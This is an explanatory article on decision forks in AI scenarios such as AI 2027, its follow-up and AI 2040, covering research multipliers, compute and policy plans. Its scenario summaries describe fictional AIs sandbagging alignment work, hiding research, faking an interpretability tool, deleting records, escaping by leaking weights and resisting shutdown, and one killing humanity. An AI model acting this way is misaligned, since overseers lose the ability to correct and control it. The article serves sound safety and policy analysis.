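# Decisions to slow, pause or race as branch points in AI scenarios

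## What a branch point is and what sets the pace of AI progress

An AI scenario is a story about how artificial intelligence could develop over the coming years, with dates, actors and events that follow from one another. Research groups and think tanks write these stories because the subject has few close historical parallels. Some scenarios contain a branch point, where one decision or event splits the story into different continuations. In the best-known recent cases, a company or government has a powerful new system and some reason to distrust it, and must choose whether to press on, slow down or stop. That choice determines how fast AI improves in each continuation, and therefore when almost all later events happen.

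Many scenarios have no branches. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) tells a single story from 2022 to 2026. He wrote each year as if the previous one had happened. He later co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which splits into a "race" and a "slowdown" ending. A scenario set is two or more stories meant to be compared. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a larger set, with five core scenarios that each have two paths, giving ten endings.

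### Forecasts, scenarios and recommendations

A forecast attaches a probability to an event that someone can later check. In a small pilot survey, METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked eight specialists and ten "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in prediction contests) how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. The median specialist gave 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Neither group had to describe a sequence of events leading to that speed-up, as a scenario writer does. Each step added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true exactly as written.

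A scenario can differ from its authors' forecast. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the research supplement to *AI 2027*, estimates the length of takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI far beyond the best humans. Assuming that takeoff begins in March 2027, it puts the median end in April 2028, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, takeoff finishes in December 2027, which is within that range but four months before the median. The AI Futures Project later added a note to the scenario explaining that, at publication, 2027 was the group's single most likely year for AI that matches people across the board, but its median was somewhat later.

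In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland argued that writing a concrete scenario is useful because other people can point to the step they think would not happen. He also thought that a story feels more pressing to a wide audience than an abstract argument does. However, a vivid story can also seem more probable than it is.

Recommendations are a third category, and they can take the same form as scenarios. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tells a dated story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one it finds plausible enough to aim for, so the 2040 in the title is a target. *AI 2027* aimed instead for predictive accuracy and stated that it did not recommend either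 ending. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios fall between the two. They are "not predictive" and are meant to show policymakers plausible paths and the decisions along them.

### A branch point in miniature

Suppose a company called Halden finishes a new model in January. With it, Halden's researchers could improve their methods three times as fast as they could alone. In the same month, a tester finds that the model has falsified some of its safety results. Halden's closest rival is four months behind. The directors can start using the model at once. They can withhold it and keep using last year's model, which makes research 1.5 times as fast. Or they can stop all frontier work for six months while the safety team investigates, and then use the new model.

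The story splits into three versions at the directors' meeting. All three share the model, the falsified results and the rival four months behind. If the writer changes only the directors' decision, any difference between the endings comes from that decision, which makes a branch point useful for thinking about policy.

An event outside Halden's control can split a story as sharply as a decision can. For example, one factor the Centre for Future Generations considered for its set of scenarios was a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan that cuts off the supply of AI chips.

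### What capability pace depends on

Capability pace is how fast the abilities of the most advanced AI systems grow, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use those systems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) name two common measures and note that both have flaws. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score, and METR's time horizon tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

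AI progress depends on several inputs. The first is compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. The second is research labour, the people (and increasingly the AI systems) who design experiments, write code and interpret results. Labour and compute together produce the third input, better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute. Data matters too, and some researchers hold that much apparent algorithmic progress is really better data.

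METR's notion of effective compute puts hardware and algorithms on one scale. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of the yearly growth of each part. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and a standard estimate for algorithmic progress is threefold a year. Together, these imply that effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold a year, with algorithms contributing a little over two fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. This split is uncertain because other estimates of algorithmic progress run up to tenfold a year, and public data on training compute is scarce for models released after 2024.

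Developers need compute both for the large final training run and for the many smaller experiments that show which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Extra researchers, human or artificial, may therefore achieve little if they have to wait for chips.

### When AI speeds up AI research

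Once AI systems can do part of AI research, they create a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The usual measure of this help is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, if a company achieves in one week with AI what would have taken it five weeks without, the multiplier is 5.

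Suppose Halden's next milestone needs 24 months of algorithmic work by humans alone, and compute stays fixed. If the directors use the new model at once, with its multiplier of 3, Halden reaches the milestone in 8 months. With last year's model, which has a multiplier of 1.5, it takes 16 months. If they pause for six months and then use the new model, it takes 14. Meanwhile, the rival builds an equally good model in May and races, reaching the milestone 12 months after Halden's meeting. Halden keeps its four-month lead only in the first branch. In the other two, the rival gets there first unless it also slows down. Holding each multiplier constant understates how far the slower branches fall behind, because in a typical scenario the multiplier rises with every new model and a developer that races pulls further ahead.

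The multiplier is easy to misread, in three ways.

The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time that experiments take to run. A ten-week project might involve five weeks of coding and five weeks of waiting for results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 100 times faster, the project still takes just over five weeks, so the multiplier is about 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding is roughly 100 times faster at the start of takeoff, and they derive from this a best-guess multiplier of only 5. Their multiplier then rises to 25 for an AI that matches the best human researcher, 250 for one that is vastly better, and 2,000 for superintelligence.

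The multiplier also applies only to algorithms. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms and the rest to growing compute. A multiplier of 3 would therefore only double the overall pace if compute kept growing as before.

The multiplier is a relative speed. In an example from the same paper, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year, and then the multiplier jumps to 100. The cost would now halve every 3.65 days, but only until diminishing returns set in. If human researchers would have reached that point after five to ten years, AI researchers would reach it within 18 to 37 days.

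Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would accelerate without growth in staff or compute only if each extra point on the Epoch index made research about 15 percent more productive. In a survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points that Anthropic's Claude models had gained since early 2025, this comes to about 9 percent a point, and the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Small changes in such assumptions can move a scenario's dates by years. When AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, the group's median date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, largely because the new model assumes that AI speeds up research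 less before that point.

### Racing, slowing, pausing

In a race branch, the leading developers continue at or near full speed. A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of capability progress without stopping it. A pause halts some or all work that raises frontier capabilities, for a set time or until some condition is met. A pause does not always cause more delay than a slowdown. Halden reached the milestone two months sooner with a six-month pause than with a slowdown. If a developer progresses more slowly because it runs short of chips, that is not a slowdown in this sense, since nobody chose it.

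Because "some or all work" can mean very different things, the effect of a decision depends on what it restricts. For example, a company can postpone a large training run, or a government can forbid training runs above a certain size. But if 90 percent of research compute goes to experiments, a rule that covers only the largest training runs lets most of the research continue.

Limits can also target internal use, which is less visible. They can prevent a developer's own researchers from using a new model to help build the next one, or require a waiting period before they do. Where AI does much of the research, such limits directly affect the multiplier. At the fork in *AI 2027*, the company in effect chooses between continuing with its newest model and reverting to a less capable one.

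The public sees releases to customers, but these are less closely tied to the pace of capability progress, because a company can keep a model off the market and still use it heavily in its own laboratory. Delaying a release affects progress mostly indirectly, because sales pay for chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect that even minor frictions in deployment would slow revenue and further growth in compute. In the short run, a delay could speed up progress if chips that would have served customers went to research instead.

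The last target is compute. Governments can limit how many chips or data centres anyone builds, or set a compute cap, which limits the share or amount of compute that may be used to raise capabilities. These limits affect both training and experiments.

### Pace as given or as chosen

A scenario writer has to decide what sets the pace of AI capabilities. The writer can treat pace as an outside driver, which the characters cannot change. Trends in compute and algorithms then fix when each new ability arrives, and the characters only decide how to respond. Or the writer can treat pace as a policy outcome, which depends on what companies and governments decide. If pace is an outside driver, Halden's milestone has one date, and the directors choose how well prepared they are when it comes. If pace is a policy outcome, the milestone has three possible dates, depending on the decisions made.

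Actual scenarios mix the two. *AI 2027* mostly extends straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores for the years up to 2026, and a decision about speed matters only later. The Centre for Future Generations uses fast versus gradual progress as one of the two variables that define its set of scenarios, and ties it to whether automated research takes off or reaches a plateau. In *AI 2040*, government action causes ten years of delay.

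The answer also depends on whose position the writer takes. Halden's directors control Halden's speed but must take their rival's as given, and the rival is in the same position. A treaty between their governments could turn both speeds into choices. Other decisions come from people who would never appear in such a story. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. Every fork in the sections that follow raises the question of whether a scenario should treat such a development as a background trend or as a choice about the pace of AI.

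## How AI 2027 splits into a race ending and a slowdown ending

The fork in *AI 2027* comes in October 2027 and concerns Agent-4, the newest model from OpenBrain. OpenBrain is a fictional American company that the AI Futures Project invented to avoid singling out a real developer. Its main foreign rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company that leads a nationalised research effort. Agent-4 arrives in September. One copy does better AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. They make the company's algorithmic progress about 50 times faster, equivalent to a year of ordinary research every week.

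This table gives the multiplier at each stage of takeoff and the date on which the race ending reaches it.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, faster and cheaply | 4 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the mental work of AI research, faster and cheaply | 25 | August 2027 |
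| Superhuman remote worker | Remote work, better than the best humans | 100 | None given |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | December 2027 |

Agent-4 falls between the superhuman AI researcher and the superhuman remote worker. The two endings share every event up to October, so the fork affects only later dates.

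### The evidence and the leak

OpenBrain trains its models to follow the Spec, a document that sets out their goals and rules. But most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and only a small part covers honesty. Agent-4 ends up with a strong drive to advance AI research and treats the Spec as an annoying constraint. It is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Agent-4 hides this and plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec.

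OpenBrain's staff cannot observe this directly, but they notice some odd results. When the previous model, Agent-3, tests copies of Agent-4 by adding random noise to them, the copies get better at some alignment tasks (research on giving AI systems the intended goals). Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been deliberately doing this work badly. Probes that read Agent-4's internal activity also find it thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. The alignment team already had reason to worry, because its training methods had failed to remove deception from models it had made deceptive as an experiment.

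Each result could have an innocent explanation, since probes give false alarms and Agent-4 has to think about deception when it studies alignment. Less worried colleagues add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it in a secure data centre. But Agent-3 is much less capable than Agent-4, which also runs the company's cybersecurity.

In *AI 2027*, worried researchers circulate a memo, and the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is weaker. Company leaders are interested but hesitate because the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas officials and executives, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders, India,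 Israel, Russia and China call for a pause.

The AI Futures Project thinks it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4. Without the memo there would be no leak and no vote, and OpenBrain would keep racing without anyone deciding to. The branch point therefore depends on both a lucky discovery and the decision that follows.

### The committee and its vote

When the leak happens, the White House is already worried about job losses and the power of a private company. It expands an existing defence contract to create an Oversight Committee of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs down after employees protest. The OpenBrain executives and senior Department of Defense officials who decide whether to slow research would lose a lot of power if it slowed.

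The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that the whole project now depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it risks an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead over China. To keep that lead while slowing down, the government would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty.

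OpenBrain's two-month lead over China matters because, at Agent-4's speed, OpenBrain does about eight years of ordinary algorithmic research in that time. China also had less AI compute in August, with 10 percent of the world's total against OpenBrain's 20 percent, and its AI systems sped up research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain's.

The chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while research continues at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, because of public pressure and the members' fear of misalignment.

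The pressure and fear are the same in both versions, and the endings differ because two of the ten committee members vote differently. AI 2027 does not identify those two members or explain what changes their minds. It therefore shows what follows from each vote but gives little help to a reader who wants to know how to bring about a vote to slow down.

### The race ending

OpenBrain edits the Spec and gives Agent-4 some extra training. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is still misaligned. It continues to design Agent-5, while about ten human alignment researchers and many copies of Agent-3 try to keep up. In November, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally, as 400,000 copies that share one memory. Agent-5 can predict which evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which works on every test case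 but wrongly shows Agent-5's thoughts as harmless.

By now DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader, who fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the American president that there is no reason to stop while winning, and he agrees.

Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. By mid-2028, Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's compute, advises the government and is available to the public. America and China build economic zones where AI directs the factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It serves the two misaligned systems that designed it, though the countries' leaders believe it will serve both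 nations. In mid-2030, when humans have become an obstacle to its expansion, Consensus-1 kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

### The slowdown ending

The committee does not shut Agent-4 down at once, because a strong faction still wants to race. OpenBrain first locks the copies' shared memory, so the half a million copies have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read and check for lies. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who give it five times as much expertise in the field.

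The enlarged team isolates older versions of Agent-4 and asks each one the same detailed questions about its research. The versions cannot coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had largely solved how neural networks work inside and had hidden the solution so it could align the next system to itself. OpenBrain's leaders only then shut Agent-4 down and restart older models such as Agent-3.

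In the slowdown ending, the committee gets its proof only after it has voted to slow down. In the race ending, Agent-4 is hiding the same research, but nobody questions isolated copies of the model. By November Agent-5 is suppressing anything incriminating, so members who wait for conclusive evidence before slowing down will never receive it.

The team's main project is Safer-1, a replacement model that has to think in English so that humans can read its reasoning. Agent-3 and Agent-4 think in long lists of numbers, which AI 2027 calls neuralese. To build Safer-1, OpenBrain starts from Agent-2, an older model, and removes the neuralese. It avoids training the written reasoning to look good, since that would teach the model to hide its thoughts, and it rewords the reasoning to disrupt any secret code. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that OpenBrain uses Agent-4, the model under suspicion,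 to help train Safer-1, because humans alone would be too slow.

Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it cannot plot much without the researchers reading about it. In exchange, the multiplier falls from 70 with Agent-4 to 20.

In November the president closes the frontier projects of the five trailing American companies under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. The other companies' leaders cooperate in return for a role in the merged project.

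By December, OpenBrain and DeepCent have systems of similar ability. China wants both countries to slow down, and diplomats consider a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but neither side wants to seem to give in, so they agree on nothing. In January 2028, OpenBrain finishes Safer-2, the first model in the story that has the goals its developers intended. The researchers develop it by trying many training methods on misaligned models and reading the models' reasoning to see what went wrong. Safer-3 follows in February with a multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model.

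The president then faces a second choice about speed. Safer-3 describes three options: hold back and let China overtake, race as hard as possible, or make a deal. He decides to race, so the slowdown lasts only a few months. When the superintelligent Safer-4 arrives in April 2028, some staff beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

In July the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty. The Chinese system is misaligned, but it is weaker than the American one and accepts a share of the resources in space. Humans survive and become rich, but the Oversight Committee now controls the most powerful technology in the world. The committee could share this power with Congress and the public or keep it permanently, and AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible.

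### A delay of four months

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier soon after the vote | 70 | 20 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Public release of superhuman AI | Mid-2028 | May 2028 |
| Treaty between America and China | 2029 | July 2028 |
| Result | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | Humans survive, under AI that a small committee controls |

The slowdown delays superintelligence by four months, and OpenBrain spends three of those months recovering lost capability. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Safer-2 in January 2028 is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. A rival two months behind would reach the same level in December, which fits the scenario's account of how OpenBrain loses its lead. OpenBrain regains it mainly because it now has five times as much compute as DeepCent. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent, by about 25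 percent in December and 40 percent in February.

Even during the slowdown, Safer-1 makes OpenBrain's research 20 times faster, so the company does a year of ordinary algorithmic research every 18 days. The speedup was 10 times in June 2027 and 25 times in August, so the slowdown only returns OpenBrain to its speed of that summer.

The slowdown ending's four-month delay in reaching superintelligence is also short compared with the AI Futures Project's uncertainty about the pace of AI progress. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything over the course of 2027. The AI Futures Project thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it might take as little as about ten weeks or as long as five years. A forecaster who cared only about when superintelligence arrives could almost ignore the vote. Some later events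 even happen earlier in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. The treaty comes sooner, and OpenBrain expects to make a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, half a year earlier.

The vote on whether to slow down decides whether humanity survives. The four-month delay is enough only because AI does most of the alignment research, which AI 2027 estimates would take hundreds of top human researchers many years on their own. OpenBrain also switches to a design whose reasoning people can check. Pausing work on Agent-4 for four months and then continuing with the same design would not have achieved this. Much of the benefit in the slowdown ending therefore comes from what the company does during the delay, and the story cannot show how much the delay would achieve without the new design.

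### How the authors wrote the endings

The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021, until it reached an ending. The team then discarded that draft and started over the same way. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of the companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. It wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular result.

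The AI 2027 team wrote the slowdown ending after the race ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that it was harder to write, because they were looking for a good outcome from a bad starting position. For the race ending, the team asked what would most plausibly happen next, whereas for the slowdown ending they asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. A reader who treats the two as equally likely outcomes of a close vote therefore misunderstands how the team produced them.

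AI 2027 recommends neither ending, but it favors the vote to slow down at the fork. It disagrees with many later decisions in the slowdown ending and describes that ending's alignment assumptions as optimistic. Success in this ending depends partly on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles".

AI 2027 nevertheless argues that the slowdown ending resembles what several real companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude from conversations with staff at frontier companies that most of these people expected no slowdown and were in effect hoping for the race ending with an AI that is not misaligned.

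### Is only the race ending realistic?

Max Harms criticized the slowdown ending in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in a series where authors speak only for themselves. He admired the scenario and largely shared its forecast, including a strong chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. But he thought the slowdown ending contained "wildly optimistic miracles" and that readers should treat it as an exercise in hope. He accepted that it was not meant to be realistic, though he suspected he found it even less realistic than its authors did.

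Some of Harms's reasons concern the politics before the vote. He expected many serious people to dismiss the *New York Times* report as exaggerated, and pointed out that if 20 percent of Americans name AI as the most important problem, most still do not take it seriously. He also predicted that systems like Agent-3 would try to escape and lie to their operators, and that only alignment researchers would care. The committee would then feel much less pressure to slow down. The authors answer that the White House has its own motives, such as fear of OpenBrain's power, which do not depend on the public believing the memo. These motives make a vote to slow down fairly believable, more so than much of what follows.

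Harms's objection to having a single front-runner is more damaging. He saw OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as close together and expected them to stay that way, because researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. He also thought China might be level or even ahead by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for fewer chips. By AI 2027's figures, the change of model sets OpenBrain back three months. It can just about manage this delay when DeepCent is two months behind and the American rivals are three to nine months behind. If several companies were within a few weeks of each other, one that slowed down alone would fall well behind before Safer-2 was ready, so the government would have to slow or absorb all of them at once.

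However, this objection does not clearly favour the race ending as written, because that ending also assumes a single leader, whose model gains influence over the American government without a domestic competitor. Harms's version of 2027 would add to the pressure to race, but it would change both endings.

The race ending also depends on a premise both branches share, that Agent-4 is misaligned and indifferent to people. Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care about humans to some extent, in which case a vote to continue might end much less badly. The race ending is the more natural continuation if the reader accepts the premise, but the story provides no independent evidence for it.

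Harms did not object to slowing down in general. He saw a decent chance that superintelligence would take decades and wanted people to push for that outcome. He argued that researchers could already do useful alignment work on existing models, so they no longer needed to rush ahead to study more advanced ones. His criticism is therefore compatible with a slowdown that starts earlier and lasts longer than OpenBrain's.

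### A fork with close rivals and a model that resists

The slowdown ending assumes that Agent-4 lets OpenBrain shut it down and that no American rival is close enough to take advantage. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, drops both assumptions. OpenBrain's fictional competitors NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are each one month behind at the start of 2027, a gap its writers considered closer to the real industry in early 2026. They kept the 2027 dates to avoid changing too much at once. But they also made alignment slightly easier, the government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important, so differences from the original cannot all come from the two main changes.

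Initially, none of the three companies wants to slow down first, because it would lose to the other two. In the spring, an update written by a NeuroMorph model causes the deaths of four hospital patients. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of compute it uses for safety from 4 to 9 percent. OpenBrain does not slow down, and its lead grows.

In September, Agent-4 foresees that OpenBrain might discover its goals and shut it down. *AI 2027* had considered an escape possible but unlikely, since the AI would risk discovery and lose the chance to design its successor. In the follow-up, Agent-4 finds a less risky way to escape. It helps run OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. At DeepCent, that copy secretly joins forces with the Chinese company's own misaligned system. This happens before the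 memo reaches the *New York Times* on October 10.

The decision that follows is better informed than the one in *AI 2027* but achieves less. After Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, the president orders Elaris's Elara-3 and OpenBrain's Agent-4 to test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 deletes incriminating records and casts suspicion on its rival, so the results are ambiguous. The government still concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut down every running copy. DeepCent, unsure what to believe, freezes its own copies but keeps the weights. Before the freeze, Agent-4 sends further copies of itself to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers around the world. By early November, DeepCent has used what it learned from Agent-4 to overtake the Americans.

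In *AI 2027*, shutting down Agent-4 removes the danger from that model but loses a few months of progress. In the follow-up, the government accepts the same delay, but the model survives. A slowdown that depends on switching off a system works only if every copy can be reached, so the security of the weights matters before anyone votes on a slowdown.

Close rivals also help in one respect, because once Agent-4 is gone, the United States can turn to a capable Elaris model that the government increasingly trusts instead of falling back on a much weaker one. In November the president again uses the Defense Production Act to concentrate compute. In *AI 2027* the extra chips went to OpenBrain, which had built the misaligned model. Here the government makes OpenBrain sell most of its compute to Elaris, which devotes 20 percent of its total compute to alignment and control.

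## Scenario sets with more than two choices

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* combines several ways of slowing down, from giving up the best model to cyberattacks on a rival, so readers cannot tell which mattered most. *AI 2040* separates them. At its fork in 2029, the United States chooses among five plans, and AI progresses at a different speed under each.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* on July 9, 2026. Thomas Larsen, who earlier founded an AI safety advocacy group, led the work and had the final say on its content. The group keeps revising the text, so published figures from it differ. For example, the American government in the scenario pays every adult a yearly dividend from fees on AI chips and robots. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a launch-day post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives the payment as $1.6 million in 2035.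 The consultant Ryuta Hamamoto rechecked the text on October 4 for *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) and found about $1 million.

*AI 2040* assumes that, without intervention, AI would automate all of AI research in 2030, three years later than in *AI 2027*. When the project began, Larsen thought there was about an even chance that this would happen by 2030. Kokotajlo had picked 2027 for the first scenario in the same way, and he expects events to move somewhat faster than *AI 2040* depicts. The group wanted the two scenarios to cover different parts of its uncertainty.

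### The choice in 2029

All five versions share one history until 2029. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. In 2028, the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. The next president then has to choose. A president can restrict every American developer and negotiate with China, whereas the ten committee members in *AI 2027* decided what one company would do.

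Under Plan D, the race, the president promises light regulation and leaves the pace to the companies. They automate their own research and run at nearly full speed while spending at least 1 percent of their resources on safety. (Spending less would be Plan E.) Early in 2030, AI takes over coding and makes AI software research five times as fast as it is today. The multiplier reaches 25 by the middle of the year and 2,000 by the end. Superintelligence arrives in early 2031 with a multiplier of 10,000. These multipliers are relative to today's research, whereas those in *AI 2027* are relative to research by humans alone. The scenario refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027* for what happens next.

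In Plan C, "burn the lead", the leading American company uses part of its head start to work on safety. The president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to company heads, China and other governments. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea press for a deal. The talks fail because China insists on checking American compliance itself and the United States will not let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading company reluctantly pauses when research is close to fully automated. Competitors catch up and China narrows the gap. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20 percent of their compute on safety and still move comfortably faster than China. Research accelerates again, and the scenario then follows the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

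Plan B tries to gain time by slowing China down. The president announces an American-led coalition, offers its members access to frontier AI and treats countries outside it as adversaries. The government merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the main American companies into one project under presidential control. Other countries ask how they can check what the Americans are doing and get no satisfying answer. The two sides move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, since each fears that the other will reach superintelligence first. By 2031 the president has two bad options: hand control to the AI systems or escalate towards war.

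The paper expresses "complicated feelings" about Plan B. If a government carried it out well, it might allow a longer slowdown than Plan C. But a government could easily do the sabotage and skip the slowdown. The world would then have all the dangers of the race, plus an early conflict and more power in the president's hands.

Under Plan S, the shutdown, the president seeks a worldwide moratorium and China agrees. The agreement stops large training runs and bans research into better algorithms. Existing models keep running, and because chips move from training to everyday use, people can use roughly twice as much AI as before. By the end of 2030 the agreement covers 99 percent of the world's AI compute. Secret projects appear in many places, but computer scientists come to see AI research the way biologists see human cloning, and talented people leave the field. AI progress continues, but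 at least ten times slower than before.

These four stories are much less detailed than Plan A's, which is the only one with a year-by-year history up to 2040. One of the AI Futures Project authors confirmed this in an online discussion after the launch and said the four endings were deliberately ambiguous. Any ranking of the five plans therefore depends more on the authors' estimates than on what happens in the stories.

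### Plan A year by year

In 2029 the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes a joint slowdown. China accepts because its leaders worry about job losses and rogue AI too, and fear what America might do with superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten points out that China is also behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

The agreement starts with a pause, which both governments can check more easily than a complicated rule. Nobody may start a new training run, but people can keep using existing models. Owners of large data centres and chip factories declare their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined what is now the Consortium.

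Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. The Consortium slows down whenever it needs more time to be confident about safety. Developers make almost all AI research public, so that rivals and auditors can see how each company trained its models. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier, which removes the reward for a secret lead. The Consortium prefers kinds of progress that governments can undo.

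In Plan A, today's AI companies still train the models, but only in monitored data centres and only up to a common ceiling on capabilities. America and China raise this ceiling at the same time and rate. The two governments choose the pace again each time they move the ceiling, whereas in *AI 2027* a committee voted once to slow down.

Under the fourth principle, the Consortium holds back algorithms and lets the remaining progress come from more compute, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a better algorithm once it has leaked. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, total compute increases about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while software progress pauses from about 2030. If the first increase starts in 2030, compute grows four- to fivefold a year until 2033 and slightly less than doubles each year after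 that. The earlier rate is roughly how fast the compute of frontier training runs has grown since 2010, although the historical figure covers single training runs and Plan A's covers the world's whole stock of chips.

Axios's launch story, *First look* (2026), summed up the proposal as "slow everything down". This is misleading because Plan A removes most of algorithms' contribution to AI progress but barely slows the growth of compute for several years. The extra chips are useful for safety research and the economy, but Forethought objects that they would also make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement broke down.

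Other readers in the same online discussion proposed different ways to slow AI progress. One suggested a "Plan A*" that would heavily restrict the supply of compute while letting algorithms continue to improve slowly, and guessed that in many cases this could gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Another argued that most past progress in AI had come from researchers freely sharing ideas, so a serious slowdown would have to restrict publication. One of the scenario's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and developers' safety claims, but was open to them if there were enough political will.

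From 2030 to 2035, the governments raise the ceiling through the human range. The economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, and by 2035 AI systems and robots do about 85 percent of all work, measured by economic value. That year, AI matches or surpasses top human experts in every field, and the governments stop raising the ceiling.

They stop there because until then they rely mainly on control, which means holding the AI systems in data centres the systems cannot escape from and having other AI systems watch everything they do. In Alexander's account, control can work with AI at the level of top human experts but would fail against superintelligence, so the governments use the pause to have enormous numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment. By 2039 people begin to trust the results. In 2040 regulators loosen the limits, governments hand more institutions over to AI, and developers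 resume a careful expansion towards superintelligence.

Plan A is a pause of about a year, a five-year slowdown and then a second pause of about five years. It delays superintelligence by nine or ten years compared with Plan D. The first two dates follow from what the governments agree to do, but the last is less fixed. Alexander writes that superintelligence follows so soon after 2040 only "for narrative flow". He thinks that if the trusted AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should wait. He worries more about earlier delays, when the agreement could still fall apart.

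### Recommended choices and predicted effects

The AI Futures Project recommends that governments carry out Plan A and predicts what would happen if they did. In the story, America makes wise choices by assumption, while other countries act in their own interest, including by trying to thwart America when that benefits them. The president's offer is therefore a recommendation, whereas China's agreement in 2029 is a claim about how China would plausibly respond, which a critic can dispute.

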